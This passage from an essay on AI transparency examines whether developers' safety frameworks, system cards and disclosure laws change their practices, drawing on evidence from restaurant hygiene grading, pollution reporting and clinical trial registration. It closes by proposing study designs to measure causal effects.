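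Zhu also examined whether developers announce changes to their safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions. Developers announced nothing about 30% of the material changes. Under Zhu's stricter measure, which also counts changes mentioned only in general terms as unannounced, the figure was 64%.

Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A Claude-based system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment also counted as a weakening. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but they give reason not to assume that a published promise will last. They do not show that publication made companies weaken their promises, since companies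 may revise private policies just as often.

Publishing a marked-up copy of the new version would solve much of this problem. When Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Without it, two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict measure. Zhu points out that California and the EU require developers to justify revisions but not to list every change.

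STREAM's effect on reporting is also unclear. Reed and colleagues graded only reports from before the standard appeared, and at least one gap they found remained in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. STREAM may have influenced other parts of the cards, but nobody seems to have tested this.

OpenAI's publication of its loss data drew a much quicker response. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in an article replying to OpenAI's. This is strong evidence that one company's disclosure can lead another to publish more. Anthropic also proposed better ways to measure progress, but it is too early to tell whether either company will train models differently as a result.

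xAI shows how difficult it is to find a single cause. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticised the company in July 2025 for launching a model without a system card. A card followed in August. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reused that card's test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) warned against high-risk uses such as medical decisions without human oversight. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI's first extensive card came with Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

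Criticism may have prompted the first of these cards, but it doesn't readily explain why xAI took another year to publish an extensive one. SB 53 came into force in between, and the EU gained the power to impose fines ten days before the launch of Grok 4.6. But the change had probably begun earlier. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI already said its main purpose was to describe the model's strengths and limitations in numbers, to show where it would be most useful, which sounds aimed more at customers than at regulators.

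Rivalry may have mattered too. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI promises to "never silently downgrade intelligence", which reads like a reply to Anthropic's hidden safeguard. SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have explained why it began to publish more, and several of these pressures could have contributed.

### Evidence from other fields

Other industries have had disclosure rules for decades. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. For years this was a leading example of disclosure that worked.

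Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit southern California just before the grades appeared. Illness then fell by a similar amount in southern counties that had not changed their grading, so the grades probably didn't cause the fall. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the re-examination removed the main evidence that the grades improved health.

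Disclosure is also more likely to work for restaurant hygiene than for AI, because an independent inspector awards the grade and customers see one letter on the door as they choose where to eat. AI developers mostly test their own models, and no single letter could cover both coding ability and weapons risk. The two cases are more alike in the incentive to game results. Restaurant scores bunched just above the 90 points needed for an A, and developers have a similar reason to aim for results just below a capability threshold.

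The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to AI reporting because companies supply the figures themselves. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year. When the first figures came out, the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value in a day, according to Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995). Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade.

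Some of that fall occurred only in the reports. Factories do not have to report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below this threshold. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements.

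Similarly, a developer could avoid AI laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation by stopping just short of it. Regulators can measure a chemical in the air, and a kilogram of lead means the same thing at every factory, but developers have no such unit for reasoning. A ranking of AI companies by self-reported capability would be much easier to manipulate than a ranking of factories by pollution.

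The most useful lesson about dropped tests comes from clinical trials. Around 2000, researchers in the US began to register trials publicly and state in advance what they would measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart-disease trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Registration made it harder to search through many outcomes and report the best one, but it may not explain the whole change, since treatments and trial methods also changed.

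A legal duty to report does not guarantee that people will comply. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors reported results by the legal deadline for 41% of 4,209 clinical trials, and reported them at all for 64%. Regulators had not fined anyone for reporting late.

AI developers could register their benchmarks and pass marks in advance, as researchers do for clinical trials. But a developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and then register only the ones it passed, while a large trial takes years and is hard to run in secret before registering it. Registration would work better if an outside body chose the questions or withheld them until the model was final.

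Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) make the broadest case against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that people rarely read disclosures, often don't understand them and seldom make better decisions afterwards, and that lawmakers respond by requiring even more disclosure. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen support the first claim in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). They found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

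Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with people making unfamiliar choices, such as patients and borrowers. Theirs is a powerful objection to using a 300-page system card to inform ordinary customers. It is weaker when the readers are rivals, regulators or specialists, who can alert everyone else, as happened with Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

### How to test for a causal effect

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they face the same laws and rivals at about the same time. A plain before-and-after comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a disclosure rule. Researchers could get closer by comparing different parts of the same cards. SB 53 covers tests for catastrophic risk but not claims about coding or mathematics. Graders who did not know the dates could score both kinds of test in cards from 2025 and 2026. The estimated effect would be:

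effect = (risk after − risk before) − (capability after − capability before)

If the average grade rose from 40% to 55% for risk tests and from 30% to 38% for capability tests, the estimated effect of SB 53 would be 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. This assumes that both grades would have risen by the same number of points without the law. The main difficulty is that the EU Code and STREAM also concern risk tests and appeared only months before SB 53 took effect, so the 7 points might be the combined effect of all three.

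A randomised experiment on Hugging Face would avoid this problem. The site could show half of developers a form when they upload a model, asking how they tested it, including the number of questions and attempts. If 15% of developers normally describe an evaluation, the study would need about 900 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. The site should assign developers rather than models to the two groups, because someone who sees the form once may remember it for the next upload.

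Researchers could measure the three possible effects separately. They could count the details in each card to see whether developers published more. They could check whether developers measured better by rerunning a random sample of the reported tests and seeing which group's figures were closer to the new results. For the third effect, they could follow the same developers for a year and test their later models on unpublished questions. Air monitors provided a similar check for the Toxics Release Inventory, since they did not depend on what the factories reported.

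The results might not apply to OpenAI or Google, which face more public attention and have far more to lose. To study companies like these, an outside group could grade every test in each card but publish only half of the grades, chosen at random. If the tests with published grades improved more in the next card, publication would be the likely cause. If a company responded by improving all its tests, the study would underestimate the effect.
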